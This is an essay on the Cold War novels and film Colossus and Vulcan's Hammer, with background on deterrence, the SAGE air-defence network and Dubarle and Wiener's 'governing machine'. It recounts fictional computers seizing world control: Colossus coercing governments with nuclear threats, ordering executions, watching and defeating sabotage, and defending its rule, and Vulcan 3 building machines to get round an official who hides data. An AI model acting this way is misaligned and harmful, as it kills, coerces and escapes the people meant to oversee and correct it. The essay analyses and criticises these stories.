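# Cold War Fiction of Supercomputers Handed World Government: Colossus and Vulcan's Hammer

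## The governing computer as a Cold War idea

In the novels *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer D. F. Jones, and *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), by the American writer Philip K. Dick, people put a computer in charge of keeping the peace, and the computer ends up ruling them. Jones's computer controls the American nuclear arsenal, while Dick's sets policy for a world government. Both books belong to a small group of Cold War stories about machines that govern. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have returned to them, especially *Colossus*, as an early picture of what could go wrong.

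A machine's *mandate* is the task that people give it when they put it in charge, such as "prevent war". An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive control over the world. A takeover can happen without violence, malice or disobedience. For example, a computer that a government lawfully installed could meet the definition if nobody can now remove or overrule it.

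### Deterrence and warning time

The stories take for granted the logic of deterrence, which their first readers knew from the newspapers. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the enemy that it would bring ruinous retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and the enemy believes that somebody would fire them.

In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a lecture by Earnest, Wong and Edwards, the historian Paul Edwards described American doctrine in the first fifteen years or so after the Second World War as "prompt use", which meant watching for Soviet bombers massing for a raid and bombing them before they took off. Nuclear weapons were scarce at first, so a country that meant to use them had to do so before it lost them. Defence also looked hopeless. In the Battle of Britain, which Edwards gave as the best record in air warfare, the defenders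 shot down about 10% of the attacking planes, and even half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. The danger of prompt use was that a false alarm could lead the United States to start a war.

Missiles left far less time to respond to an attack than bombers had. A bomber took hours to cross the Arctic, while an intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and radar detects it only partway through the flight. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast arrives even sooner. In those minutes, officers have to decide whether the warning is real, reach the president, get a decision and send out the order. An enemy might gamble that this chain would break, for example because the president was dead or the communication lines were cut.

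Automating the response offered speed, but credibility matters more for these stories. A president whose country is already lost may see no point in killing millions of people on the other side, and an enemy may count on that hesitation, but a machine built to retaliate would not hesitate. The strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), with a thought experiment he called the Doomsday Machine. This protected device, wired to a computer, would destroy all human life if a set number of nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it, though the certainty that nobody could call it off would also make it frightening enough to deter an attack.

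The case against automation is that a fully automatic system has no officers to check whether a warning is real. In 1979 the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely reported a Soviet missile attack. Officers found a training tape still mounted on one of the drives, according to Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book *The Closed World* (1996).

### SAGE: a computer in the chain of command

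The nearest real thing to a computer in command was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network covering the United States and part of Canada. It grew out of alarm over the Soviet Union, which exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years before American intelligence expected, and had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited a radar station and was appalled. According to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee he then led worked out that a bomber could fly high for nine tenths of its journey and beneath the radar beams for the rest.

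The remedy was a large number of radars set close together, but they produced more data than people could combine by hand while the aircraft were still moving. Valley needed a computer that worked in real time, and the manufacturers he telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. MIT was already building one, called Whirlwind, which had begun as the controller for a flight simulator and which its Navy sponsor was about to abandon. In September 1950 a radar sent its signals down a telephone line to Whirlwind while an aircraft flew past, and the result appeared on the computer's monitor. The following year, a panel of 28 scientists endorsed a central digital computer for air defence.

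The failures of human observers strengthened the case for a computer. The Air Force had recruited volunteers to watch the sky with binoculars, and at the peak there were 305,000 of them at 8,000 posts. They mistook birds and civilian airliners for Soviet bombers. Edwards told his audience that real bombers would have arrived by the time an air base had checked a report, so commanders ignored the reports. He thought the programme was public relations.

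In SAGE, the computer tracked aircraft and guided fighters, while people decided what was hostile and whether to attack it. The fiction depends on abolishing this division of labour. The transcript of Earnest and colleagues includes the narration of an Air Force film that follows an imaginary raid. Radars send their data to a direction centre, where the computer calculates the path of every plane and displays it on screens. Operators pass any unidentified track to an identification section, whose staff judge whether it is hostile. An officer called the Weapons Director then decides to send up fighters. The computer steers them towards their targets, supervised by another officer, and guides them home afterwards. SAGE had no authority over nuclear retaliation.

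It is harder to say how much officers still decided when everything they knew came from the computer's own screen. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* includes a knob that covered an unused button position, with "Don't you feel useless" pencilled on the back.

In the part of the lecture that appears in the Computer History Museum transcript (2017), Edwards gave several reasons why the argument for computers grew stronger as the Cold War went on. Nuclear command had to be on permanent alert, centralised to guard against renegades who might take off with their own weapons, and able to run in real time. SAGE's paired computers were down for between one and ten hours a year, when most computers of the period lost weeks or months. Politicians in the novels give nearly the same reasons for obeying a computer, citing its tirelessness, central control and speed.

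SAGE was poor value as a defence. It cost between about four and twelve billion dollars in roughly 1960 prices. It was easy to jam, and Edwards said that many of its tests were fudged and that it probably would not have worked. By the time it became fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, which it could not stop. The idea behind SAGE was more successful. The Air Force, which had resisted the system, became the leading military advocate of computers, and some 25 other computerised command systems followed in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Edwards thought that SAGE's most important social legacy may have been a lasting belief that nuclear war had a technological solution. In *The Closed World* he discussed the film of *Colossus* alongside the military systems as part of the same culture. This claim about shared ways of thinking does not depend on Jones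 or Dick having studied air defence.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

A French newspaper published the idea of a computer that governs before design work on SAGE began. On 22 October 1948 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which founded and named the science of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, under a headline that translates as "Towards the governing machine". Triclot notes in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that the review was one of the first articles on the new computers in the general press. Dubarle wrote it when almost no machine in the world could properly be called a computer.

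Dubarle reasoned from devices that existed or soon would. An anti-aircraft predictor calculates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will most probably be a moment later, and a chess machine picks a good move. Dubarle thought these devices showed that a machine could, within limits, forecast human behaviour probabilistically and choose the most favourable response. He also drew on John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of choosing well against opponents who are also choosing, and treated public life as a game with a great many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned a *machine à gouverner* would be the best-informed player and the only one coordinating all the others. It could make everybody else choose between rapid ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence from outside the game.

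Dubarle did not expect this soon. Collecting and processing the data was one obstacle, but a worse one was that people react to what happens in the game and so keep changing its rules. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He saw only two ways to make such a system stable. Either the mass of players stays ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or people willingly leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges for the sake of stability. Both novels open with a situation close to the second. Dubarle feared that it would end in a huge world state where deliberate injustice was necessary for the "statistical happiness of the masses", which he called, in Wiener's translation, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He advised the builders of cybernetics to take on some anthropologists, and perhaps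 a philosopher.

English readers know Dubarle's article from Wiener's long quotation of it. In the French text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle imagined the machine serving either many states or "un gouvernement unique de la planète", a single government of the planet. Wiener's version has "a human government of this planet". The original links the governing computer to world government more clearly, and the two appear together in Dick's novel and at the end of Jones's.

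Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), where he called the review "very penetrating". He thought the governing machine was far too crude to achieve "autonomous control over humanity". He feared instead that a person or group might use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else, or that political leaders might adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener believed that a sort of governing machine in this second sense already existed on both sides of the Cold War, in the mechanical thinking of the men who made policy.

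Wiener and Dubarle disagree less than it seems. In Dubarle's article too, the state is the player and the machine is its instrument. Neither man predicted an AI takeover. Wiener's reassurance was also provisional. He wrote that people were protected "so far" because machines could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human affairs. A few pages earlier, he had observed that a chess machine that could learn, but did not have the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints, might turn without notice into a machine doing something else. He also recalled the fairy tales that teach children to be careful with three wishes, and by 1960 he was warning directly about machines that carry out their instructions too literally.

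### The stories and their contemporaries

Novelists and filmmakers took up the possibility that Wiener had set aside. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm forbid so many risky activities that their owners have nothing left to do. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that coordinate the world economy quietly ease their opponents out of positions of influence, for the good of humanity. Dick published *Vulcan's Hammer* as a magazine story in 1956 and expanded it into a novel in 1960. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on a Soviet doomsday machine that fires automatically and that nobody can stop. Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965) is set in a city whose ruling computer has outlawed emotion. Jones's *Colossus* followed in 1966, and Joseph Sargent's film of it, *Colossus: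 The Forbin Project*, in 1970.

Unlike the others, *Colossus* and *Vulcan's Hammer* show governments handing over power deliberately, for a stated purpose, and in a way they cannot easily reverse. Williamson's robots arrive from another planet, offering their services. Kubrick's device is irrevocable, but it can do only one thing and governs nobody. *Alphaville* opens with its computer already in power. Asimov comes closest, since people built his Machines to run the economy, but nobody decided that the Machines should settle who holds influence.

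The characters deliberately make it hard to take power back from the computers. The computers' mandate is itself a reason to remove the off switch, because an enemy can hope that a president will switch off a deterrent under pressure if he is able to, and a peacekeeper that any nation can overrule will not keep the peace for long.

Readers agree on most of this, but they disagree about whether the machines take over because they obey their mandates too faithfully or because they acquire purposes of their own. They also disagree about whether to blame the computers or the people who built them and gave them weapons and legal authority. Since both machines are given power in order to end war, some readers have asked whether the result is wholly bad.

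## Colossus: how a missile computer comes to rule

At the start of *Colossus*, the computer can act on the outside world only by launching American nuclear missiles, and by the end it governs the planet. People give it nearly everything it gains in between. They connect it to its Soviet counterpart, install its cameras, build its voice and aim its missiles at new targets, sometimes because it has threatened them and sometimes because they expect to benefit. Joseph Sargent's film keeps the outline of Jones's novel but changes some places, several deaths and the last line.

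### Activation and the link to Guardian

The film opens with Dr Charles Forbin, the designer of Colossus, walking alone through a vast complex under the Rocky Mountains. In *Design fiction in sci-fi*, the interface designer Christopher Noessel describes how Forbin crosses a drawbridge, then uses a smartphone-sized remote control to shut the door, draw back the bridge and flood the moat with gamma radiation. After this, no one can get in to repair Colossus or turn it off. Nobody can cut its power from outside either, because it has its own nuclear reactor.

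The President tells the public about Colossus only after the handover. In the transcript that Noessel printed in *Overview — Colossus* (2019), he announces that the defence of the nation has been "the responsibility of a machine" since three o'clock that morning. Colossus will study intelligence, decide whether an attack is coming and respond at once with weapons it controls. He praises its lack of emotion and assures the public that it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat."

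Colossus is already powerful at this stage, but limited. Forbin tells reporters that it has more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices, which monitor radio, television, microwave, laser and satellite transmissions worldwide. It can launch missiles but cannot aim them, as Noessel points out in *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*. It communicates with people only through text and graphics on displays and printers, and it needs their help to do anything else.

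Within minutes, Colossus displays the message "There is another system" and gives its coordinates. The Soviet Union has built its own missile computer, called Guardian. CIA director Grauber admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but hadn't found out what it was. Forbin can only suggest that Colossus may be better built than he and his team had thought. The Soviet government then confirms that Guardian is running, so both superpowers have now entrusted their missiles to a computer.

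Colossus asks for a connection to Guardian. In the novel, the request is itself a warning, because the computer Forbin built "shouldn't be able to ask at all", according to the novel's publisher, Hachette Australia. Forbin agrees anyway, since talking to the enemy's computer seems compatible with defending the country. In the film, the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The Soviets also agree, and according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, both governments first take precautions to protect their secrets.

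The conversation starts with the multiplication table, which amuses the staff. Polster and Ross, in *Colossus*, transcribed the scene for their collection of mathematics in films. Grauber telephones to ask whether this is a "colossal sense of humour", and Forbin replies that multiplication is surely not classified this year. In less than an hour the computers reach calculus. Soon Forbin cannot follow the printout, but he lets the exchange run because his team can analyse the paper later and may learn something new. A few hours of study have already given them a new statement of gravitation. In the same call, Grauber mentions that Guardian is not concentrated in one area, so the Soviet machine offers no single site to attack.

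Noessel objects that the film tells its audience about the computer's intelligence without showing much of it. Forbin's colleague Dr Cleo Markham reports, as one early feat, that Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, but ordinary automation could do that. The scientific discoveries are stronger evidence of intelligence, but the audience has only Forbin's word for them.

The computers then switch to a language that nobody on either side can read. The governments had opened the link to learn each other's secrets, and now they cannot tell whether it is giving away their own, so the two leaders agree to cut the link.

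### The missile launches

After the link is cut, Colossus first looks for another path to Guardian, and a wall map in Washington shows it testing one communication route after another. It then displays its demand on the screen. When the President refuses, it adds a threat, which Parks quotes in *Colossus*: "If link not restored action will be taken." The President insists that Colossus must obey. Colossus launches a missile at an oil complex in western Siberia, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas.

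The two governments built their computers to fire missiles at each other's countries, and each government depends on its own computer to shoot down incoming missiles. The computers can therefore enforce their ultimatum with the powers they already have, and neither has to attack its own country. They only have to cooperate, although their builders assumed they would be enemies.

The Americans restore their side of the link in time, and Colossus destroys the incoming missile. Soviet technicians are still trying to reconnect Guardian when the American missile hits the oil complex and a nearby town. Parks gives the town's population as 6,000, while Noessel writes that hundreds of thousands were killed. The lower figure fits the film better, since the computer later says it destroyed "thousands".

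The launch also breaks the President's promise that Colossus could not act without a threat, since nobody had attacked the United States. Either the promise was false or Colossus counted the loss of its link to Guardian as a threat, and in both cases the President had misunderstood the machine he was switching on.

Both governments lie about what has happened. The Americans announce that a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite for the ruined town. The cover stories give officials time to plan, but they leave the rest of the world unaware that the two largest nuclear arsenals are no longer under human control. The public eventually learns of the takeover from the computer.

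### Ruling through other people

Forbin flies to Rome to meet Dr Kuprin, the designer of Guardian, because they hope the computers cannot hear them there. Colossus demands to speak to Forbin, and the staff eventually tell it where he is. The computers want Forbin back in America, but they regard Kuprin as redundant. They have no agents of their own, so they order the Soviet government to kill him and threaten to destroy Moscow if it refuses. Soviet agents arrive by helicopter and kill him. In *Colossus*, a podcast discussion recorded in 2026, Wright and Nelson dwell on this killing because the computers have found a way to make humans kill humans. The computers use the nuclear threat, which deterrence aims at a foreign enemy, to coerce a government's own officials.

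Forbin is more useful to the computer alive, because it needs an intermediary to deal with people. It puts him under constant surveillance. His staff install cameras and microphones around the programming office and in the missile silos, and Forbin has to give the computer a tour of the building, explaining what each camera can see. A display in his living quarters swivels to face him wherever he sits.

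Forbin keeps one gap in the surveillance. At a last unmonitored meeting with his team, he proposes that Markham pretend to be his mistress so that they can ask for privacy. The computer asks how many nights a week he requires sex. When he answers "Every night", it corrects him, "Not want. Require", and he settles for four. This privacy is the computer's one concession to human needs. Markham uses those nights to pass messages between Forbin and the others plotting against the machine, and the pretence turns into a real romance.

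The staff also build a speech synthesiser to the computer's specification. The computer uses it to announce that Colossus and Guardian have become one. Noessel calls the merged machine Unity, which is also the name of the world government in *Vulcan's Hammer*.

Guardian, the Soviet computer, survives as part of a merged machine with Colossus, its American counterpart. TCM's synopsis describes the two computers "working together" when they order Kuprin's death, and SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says they finish the film in charge "as a single entity". USC Scalar's *Colossus* mistakenly has Colossus destroy Guardian after they pool their data and before it takes over both countries' missiles. That would make the film about an American machine winning the Cold War, but neither side wins, because both governments lose their deterrents to the merged machine.

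The merged machine next orders both governments to retarget their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. It still cannot do this itself, so human crews must go to the missiles. By then Forbin has concluded that the computer cannot be reached and that its only real power lies in the warheads. He has proposed that crews secretly replace the detonation triggers with fakes, which the two governments expect to take three years. The retargeting order gives the crews an excuse to visit the missiles much sooner, and Forbin's group celebrates. Obeying the order also brings the rest of the world within the machine's range, including countries that had never given a computer authority over anything. The conspirators accept this because they expect the missiles to be harmless soon.

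One of the programmers suggests a quicker method, hiding an overload in an ordinary test program and feeding it to the machine during routine maintenance. The attempt fails, and the machine orders the people responsible, two technicians by TCM's count, executed outside the building where they worked. It names their replacements and orders that the bodies lie there for 24 hours before cremation. Nelson could think of no technical reason for leaving them there. The likely purpose is to frighten everybody who has to walk past, and if so, the machine has learned how people respond to terror.

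It then produces plans for a larger computer on Crete and leaves humans to move the island's half a million inhabitants. When Forbin asks how anyone is supposed to do this, the machine answers that if man cannot solve the problem, it can. After the executions, this sounds like a threat. Noessel's scene-by-scene summary puts the order for Crete before the worldwide broadcast, while some other accounts put it afterwards.

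For the broadcast, the machine requires television and radio stations around the world to connect to its system. Forbin's group had celebrated the sabotage, but partway through the broadcast the machine reveals that it has been watching the disarming all along. It detonates two of the warheads in their silos, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, killing thousands of people as a warning against further sabotage.

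### The mandate and the broadcast speech

Colossus's mandate is worded more broadly at the end of the film than at the beginning. The President gives Colossus the defence of the nation and of "the free world", and describes a system that responds when an attack is coming. In the later broadcast, the merged machine says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war", and declares this object attained. The mandate is also narrow at the start of the novel. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the American edition, called "defense" the key word in the President's announcement, and Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, describes a computer built to react automatically to nuclear aggression.

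The two versions are compatible, since a deterrent is meant to prevent war. But a machine built to defend one country has no mandate to intervene in wars between other countries or in how its own country is governed, while one that must prevent war has a reason to concern itself with everybody who might start one. The familiar wording comes from the computer after it has taken control, so it is weak evidence of what the builders asked for. Which version they gave it matters to the dispute over whether Colossus obeys its mandate too well or has developed a will of its own.

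Published versions of the speech differ, and some of the differences affect the sense:

- The machine offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". Noessel's transcript and TCM's both have "death", although the version "unburied dead" also circulates.
- RetroZap's *Colossus* gives the sentence about preventing war exactly as Noessel does. Strange Horizons prints "The object to construct me is to prevent war", which is barely grammatical and looks like a mishearing. TCM's version leaves the sentence out, and with it the machine's whole account of its mandate.
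- Noessel has people "understanding my beck", where TCM has "understanding my value". TCM's wording makes better sense.

The choice Colossus offers, "Obey me and live", is an ultimatum that works like deterrence. The two explosions in the middle of the speech make the threat credible. The people who built Colossus wanted a threat that no enemy could dismiss as a bluff, and Colossus now uses it against them.

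The machine then defends the killing, explaining that it was "forced to destroy thousands of people" to establish control and prevent millions of deaths later. The argument holds if a nuclear war was coming and nothing milder could have stopped it, but the machine offers no evidence for either assumption. None of the killings in the film interrupted a war. The people in the Siberian town died because two governments had cut a communication link, and the people at the silos died because the governments were trying to disarm the missiles. The direct result of the deaths was control, as the machine more or less admits. Whether the peace that follows could justify them is a separate question, and some viewers think it could.

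Much of the merged machine's promise to end famine, overpopulation and disease comes from the President. Frame Rated's *Colossus* quotes his address at the activation, in which he hopes that people will now work to eliminate war, famine and suffering and bring about "the human millennium". He adds that there must first be peace. The machine uses the same phrase when it announces that the human millennium "will be fact". Frame Rated takes this to mean that the computer had been asked to solve the world's problems, but the President was appealing to people to do that work while the computer stood guard. The machine has taken over their part as well. It also says that the benefits will arrive as it extends itself into more machines, which Forbin will have to build.

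Colossus then makes two arguments about freedom. The first is that freedom is an illusion, so people lose only "the emotion of pride". This fits badly with the speech's opening, which tells listeners that the choice is theirs, and it ignores more concrete losses, such as Forbin's privacy and the homes of everyone on Crete. The second is that being dominated by a machine hurts human pride less than being dominated by other people. This is stronger, because the audience already lived under governments that could have killed them all in a nuclear war and had handed that decision to computers without asking them. But it only compares one master with another, and doesn't show that people need one.

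Before turning to famine and freedom in its speech, Colossus also predicts that time and events will strengthen its position, and that people will defend it with a fervour based on self-interest. This is at least plausible if the machine keeps its promises about hunger and disease. After the broadcast, it tells Forbin that he will come to regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love", which self-interest alone would not produce. Forbin answers "Never!", and the film ends without showing who is right.

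### Where the novel differs

Jones set the novel in the United States of North America. Dellinger dates the whole trilogy to the second half of the twenty-second century, as the sequels do, but the first book implies the 1990s. One of its scientists says Colossus has taken up the theory of gravitation where the astronomer Fred Hoyle left it in the sixties, more than thirty years earlier.

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
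|---|---|---|
| Forbin before the activation | Has misgivings and tells the President | Shows little doubt |
| The two missiles | The computers destroy both after the leaders give in, but the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops one; the other destroys a Siberian town |
| Guardian's designer | Academician Kupri, killed along with other Guardian scientists | Dr Kuprin, killed after meeting Forbin in Rome |
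| Plan to disarm the missiles | Forbin works it out with Kupri | Forbin proposes it after Kuprin's death |
| Site of the new computer | Isle of Wight | Crete |
| Punishment for the disarming | An explosion at an American silo, then a Soviet missile on Los Angeles | Explosions at one American and one Soviet silo |
| Forbin's last word | "Never!", followed by "Never?" | "Never!" |

In the film, Colossus can defend itself by speaking of sacrificing thousands to save millions. That defence is much harder to accept in the novel, where the machine destroys Los Angeles to punish a sabotage attempt it has already defeated. Forbin begs the machine to kill him. It replies that he and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it. The question mark after his last "Never" suggests he is no longer sure the machine is wrong.

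Forbin's early doubts in the novel also alter his responsibility, because he sees the danger and completes the project anyway, for a President who is glad to be rid of the burden. When a worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everybody else. Noessel finds the film's version less believable, because nobody in the government or on Forbin's team seems to have considered what might go wrong. He would have liked to think that Forbin planned the lockout knowing what would follow, but found nothing in the film to support this.

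### Production and reception

Universal made the film for about $2 million. The Control Data Corporation lent $4.8 million worth of real computers for free. Wright and Nelson report that many of the operators on screen were the company's own technicians, because it did not want actors touching the machines. The studio considered calling the film *The Day the World Changed Hands*. It opened in New York in 1970 with no publicity and took only about $309,000 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked.

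Most critics liked the film. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* enjoyed its humour and its "marvelous, absurd dialogue", according to the excerpts on Rotten Tomatoes, though Tom Milne of *Time Out* thought that a "craven" script wasted an excellent beginning. It received a Hugo nomination for best dramatic presentation but did not win, although Frame Rated credits it with the award. Its reputation grew later, and in 1980 *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the previous decade, behind *The Exorcist*. Reviewers had also liked the novel. Kirkus found that Jones, a former naval commander publishing his first book, handled the material "with precision and assurance".

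According to SF Encyclopedia, the ending carries the usual moral that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of nuclear war, than to surrender to machines. But according to Frame Rated, Sargent wanted the audience to begin by fearing that the computer would take over and to finish by fearing that it would not.

### The sequels

Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), which opens five years after the takeover. A more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight has replaced the original and abolished war and poverty. Battles between replicas of First World War battleships, watched by crowds, take the place of wars and most sports. The prediction about devotion has come true in the Sect, whose members worship Colossus as a god. Forbin, now Colossus's director of staff, dislikes the cult but has accepted the machine's rule.

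The same book shows how cruel that rule is. Art is banned and surveillance is constant, according to Hachette New Zealand's *The Fall of Colossus*, and anyone convicted of "anti-machine activities" faces beheading. Colossus experiments on people to find out how emotions work. In one experiment that Dellinger describes, it tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. Because opponents have to hide, the worship is poor evidence that people love the machine. Markham, who has married Forbin, belongs to a secret resistance called the Fellowship. After her arrest, Colossus sends her to a centre on Tahiti for an experiment modelled on the legend of the rape of the Sabine women. This turns Forbin against Colossus.

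The Fellowship brings Colossus down with help from Mars. Radio messages from the planet lead Forbin to a mathematical problem that will disable the computer, and his colleague Blake feeds it in. As it breaks down, Colossus tries to warn Forbin about a danger from space that it had been preparing for. Blake immediately tries to seize power by threatening the world's capitals with the automated battleships. Then astronomers detect two objects leaving Mars for Earth, and Forbin receives a message not to restart Colossus, which was Earth's only defence.

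In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half of the Earth's oxygen to shield themselves from radiation from the Crab Nebula. Losing it would kill about a quarter of humanity. Hoping it will fight the Martians, Blake travels to Colorado and revives the original Colossus, which Forbin had sealed inside the mountain. Once it has the facts, Colossus recommends giving them the oxygen. It has calculated that the Sun will one day expand and swallow the Earth but not Mars, so humans will eventually need Mars as a refuge. Colossus is still protecting humanity, but over billions of years, and it is willing to let a quarter of the people now alive die to save their remote descendants.

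Jones's verdict on Colossus is milder in the sequels, though the machine is still not kind. The 1966 novel leaves Forbin horrified and powerless, but in the 1977 one people choose to switch Colossus back on because the alternative is worse. The sequels are weak evidence of what Jones intended at the outset, because he wrote them eight and eleven years later and paid little attention to continuity. Markham, for example, is 35 in the first book and 28 in the second, which is set five years later.

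Forbin never accepts the bargain. He takes command of one of the old battleships, destroys the machine that is collecting the oxygen and dies in the attack. In Dellinger's summary, only after this attack do Colossus and the Martians agree to extract the oxygen slowly enough for life on Earth to continue as before, so human defiance may deserve some of the credit. Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

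## Vulcan's Hammer: a computer given power by law

Colossus starts with missiles but no authority to govern, and it gains that authority by threats. Vulcan 3, the ruling computer in *Vulcan's Hammer*, was given its authority by agreement of the world's nations, and when the story opens in 2029 it has held absolute power over government policy for 36 years. But it began with no way of observing the world for itself. It relies on its officials to inform it and to carry out its decisions, and the trouble starts when one of them stops passing on information.

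### The laws of 1993

In Dick's future history, an atomic war ended in 1992 and left most of the planet in ruins. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had already developed a series of large computers. Vulcan 1 dates from 1970, Vulcan 2 from 1975 and Vulcan 3 from the war. Governments at first used them "in a purely advisory capacity". In 1993, fearing that another war would destroy humanity, the nations gave the computers "absolute power over the national governments in the determination of top-level policy". Fantasy Literature's review, *Vulcan’s Hammer by Philip K. Dick*, puts the number of nations at 70. The World Dick Made's online guide, *Vulcan’s Hammer*, calls the settlement the "Libson Laws", which is probably a misprint for Lisbon.

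Jason Dill, the head of the world government, explains to a class of schoolchildren why a computer was given power. He says nations had to submit to a common authority, and more realistically than in the idealistic days of the United Nations. But people running that authority would bring to it the hatred and bias that had caused the wars. A computer has no self-interest or feelings, so it could make the objective calculations that people manage only in theory.

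Dill's argument doesn't account for where a computer without passions gets its information. If people supply that information, their own interests can shape it.

Vulcan 3's mandate is also much wider than Colossus's. Colossus is given the task of defending a country and ends up governing the world in the name of preventing war. The founders of Vulcan 3's system wanted lasting peace, but the law puts the computer in charge of all high-level policy, including policy unrelated to war, so it doesn't have to reinterpret its orders to become a ruler. Formally, the AI takeover happened in 1993, but it is less clear that the computer held decisive control in practice, because it could do so little without the people around it.

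### Unity

Those people work for Unity, the world government, which is based in Geneva and divides the planet into eleven regions, each under a director. The regions do not follow the old borders. For example, Taubmann, the South American Director, is responsible for Alabama and Atlanta. The hero, William Barris, is the North American Director.

The opening chapter, which the bookseller Biblio excerpts, shows how unpopular Unity has become. In a small Alabama town, a crowd of fifty or sixty clerks, mechanics, farmers and housewives surrounds the car of a Unity official named Arthur Pitt. Over the radio, Taubmann keeps asking Pitt for a better picture of the man who seems to be in charge, to send to Vulcan 3. The crowd stalls the engine and cuts through the roof with a heat drill. Pitt burns one man's hand to ash with a beam weapon before they kill him. A second camera, disguised as a cigar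 lighter, records the attack until somebody in the crowd disconnects it. Unity had supplied the car without telling Pitt about the camera.

The man in the picture wears a brown robe, a rope belt and sandals. He belongs to the Healers, a movement that wants to smash Vulcan 3, and he may be Father Fields, a 59-year-old electrician who helped found it. Unity treats such people as mentally ill. It sent Fields to the Atlanta Psychological Correction Labs, where most patients need about a week to recover their "sanity". Fields put off his treatment for two months by being ill. Then he took an air-conditioning unit off the wall, used a spoon and a toothpick to rebuild it into an unknown device, and escaped.

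Children learn the history of the Vulcan computers at school, where teachers are supposed to give them "the proper attitudes". This teaching hasn't worked on Fields's nine-year-old daughter, Marion. She remarks in class that the laws of 1993 dethroned God, and she asks Dill whether he isn't ashamed to let a machine tell him what to do. Her teacher, Agnes Parker, is horrified. She expects to lose her job and perhaps have to sign up for "voluntary rehabilitation".

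The laws have not removed ambition from government either. Barris starts to suspect Taubmann of secret contacts with the Healers, then notices that he himself would profit from the accusation, because Dill is getting old and one of the directors will succeed him. Barris decides that he cannot trust his own suspicions, because nobody in Unity is disinterested.

Only Dill may approach Vulcan 3. The other directors submit their questions on request forms, and Dill passes them on. After Pitt's death, Barris tries to put through an emergency request. An official in Geneva asks whether he has any "first-order data" to offer. All his data is already on file, so he has to use the ordinary procedure and wait three days. He asks for Dill and learns that Dill is in conference.

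The World Dick Made compares Dill to a high priest, the one man allowed to talk to God. Legally, he answers only to Vulcan 3. But he carries every question to the computer and every answer back, so neither the directors nor the computer can easily tell what he has left out.

### What Dill hides, and how Vulcan 3 finds out

By the time of Pitt's death, Vulcan 3 has made no statement for more than fifteen months. Taubmann suggests that it may not know what to say, and he is close to the truth. Vulcan 3 makes the world's policy, but Dill has been withholding all data about the Healers, a movement that is about two years old and has whole towns on its side.

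Barris doesn't know this and mistakes Vulcan 3's silence for indifference. He protests that he cannot ignore so many deaths, because he is "not like Vulcan 3". The back cover of the 1976 Arrow edition of *Vulcan's Hammer* also wrongly says that Vulcan "ignores all questions concerning the Healers". Dill has to stop those questions from reaching the computer to keep it from learning about the Healers.

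Dill is following the advice of Vulcan 2, the older computer, which he still visits alone and trusts more than its successor. Vulcan 2 has warned him that Vulcan 3 would respond to the Healers with mass executions, so his motive is at least partly humane. But a single official and an obsolete computer are now secretly making policy on the gravest problem facing Unity, although the law gives that power to Vulcan 3. People at the top of the government are the first to get round the laws of 1993, before Vulcan 3 has broken any rule.

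The secrecy fails because Vulcan 3 can infer what it has not been shown. It communicates with Dill by a ribbon of glowing letters that appear briefly and vanish. In one session, it uses general principles of history to work out what conflicts must be developing in the world, and tells him about them. It describes a dissatisfied lower class whose members are "more concerned with gain than with security" and who see society as "an arena of adventure". Dill begins to sweat as he realises that the computer can do more than repeat human thinking at higher speed.

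Dill gave himself away by leaving out one subject. If history implies that a protest movement should exist, and the data contain no trace of one, somebody is probably removing the evidence. Dill could have avoided detection only by inventing a consistent false world in which the movement's absence made sense.

Vulcan 3 may be able to infer from general principles that a movement exists, but not its leader's name or whereabouts. For that, the computer needs information that has not passed through Dill, so it builds machines to collect it. These machines, which Barris later calls "mobile data-collecting units", are the hammers of the title.

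### The hammers

Dill meets one long before he knows what it is. He has just left the room that houses Vulcan 2 and is walking down a dusty, deserted corridor when the only light goes out. He hears a dry rustling and sees a pair of eyes, which disappear at once. He wonders whether a bat or bird came down in the elevator and got trapped.

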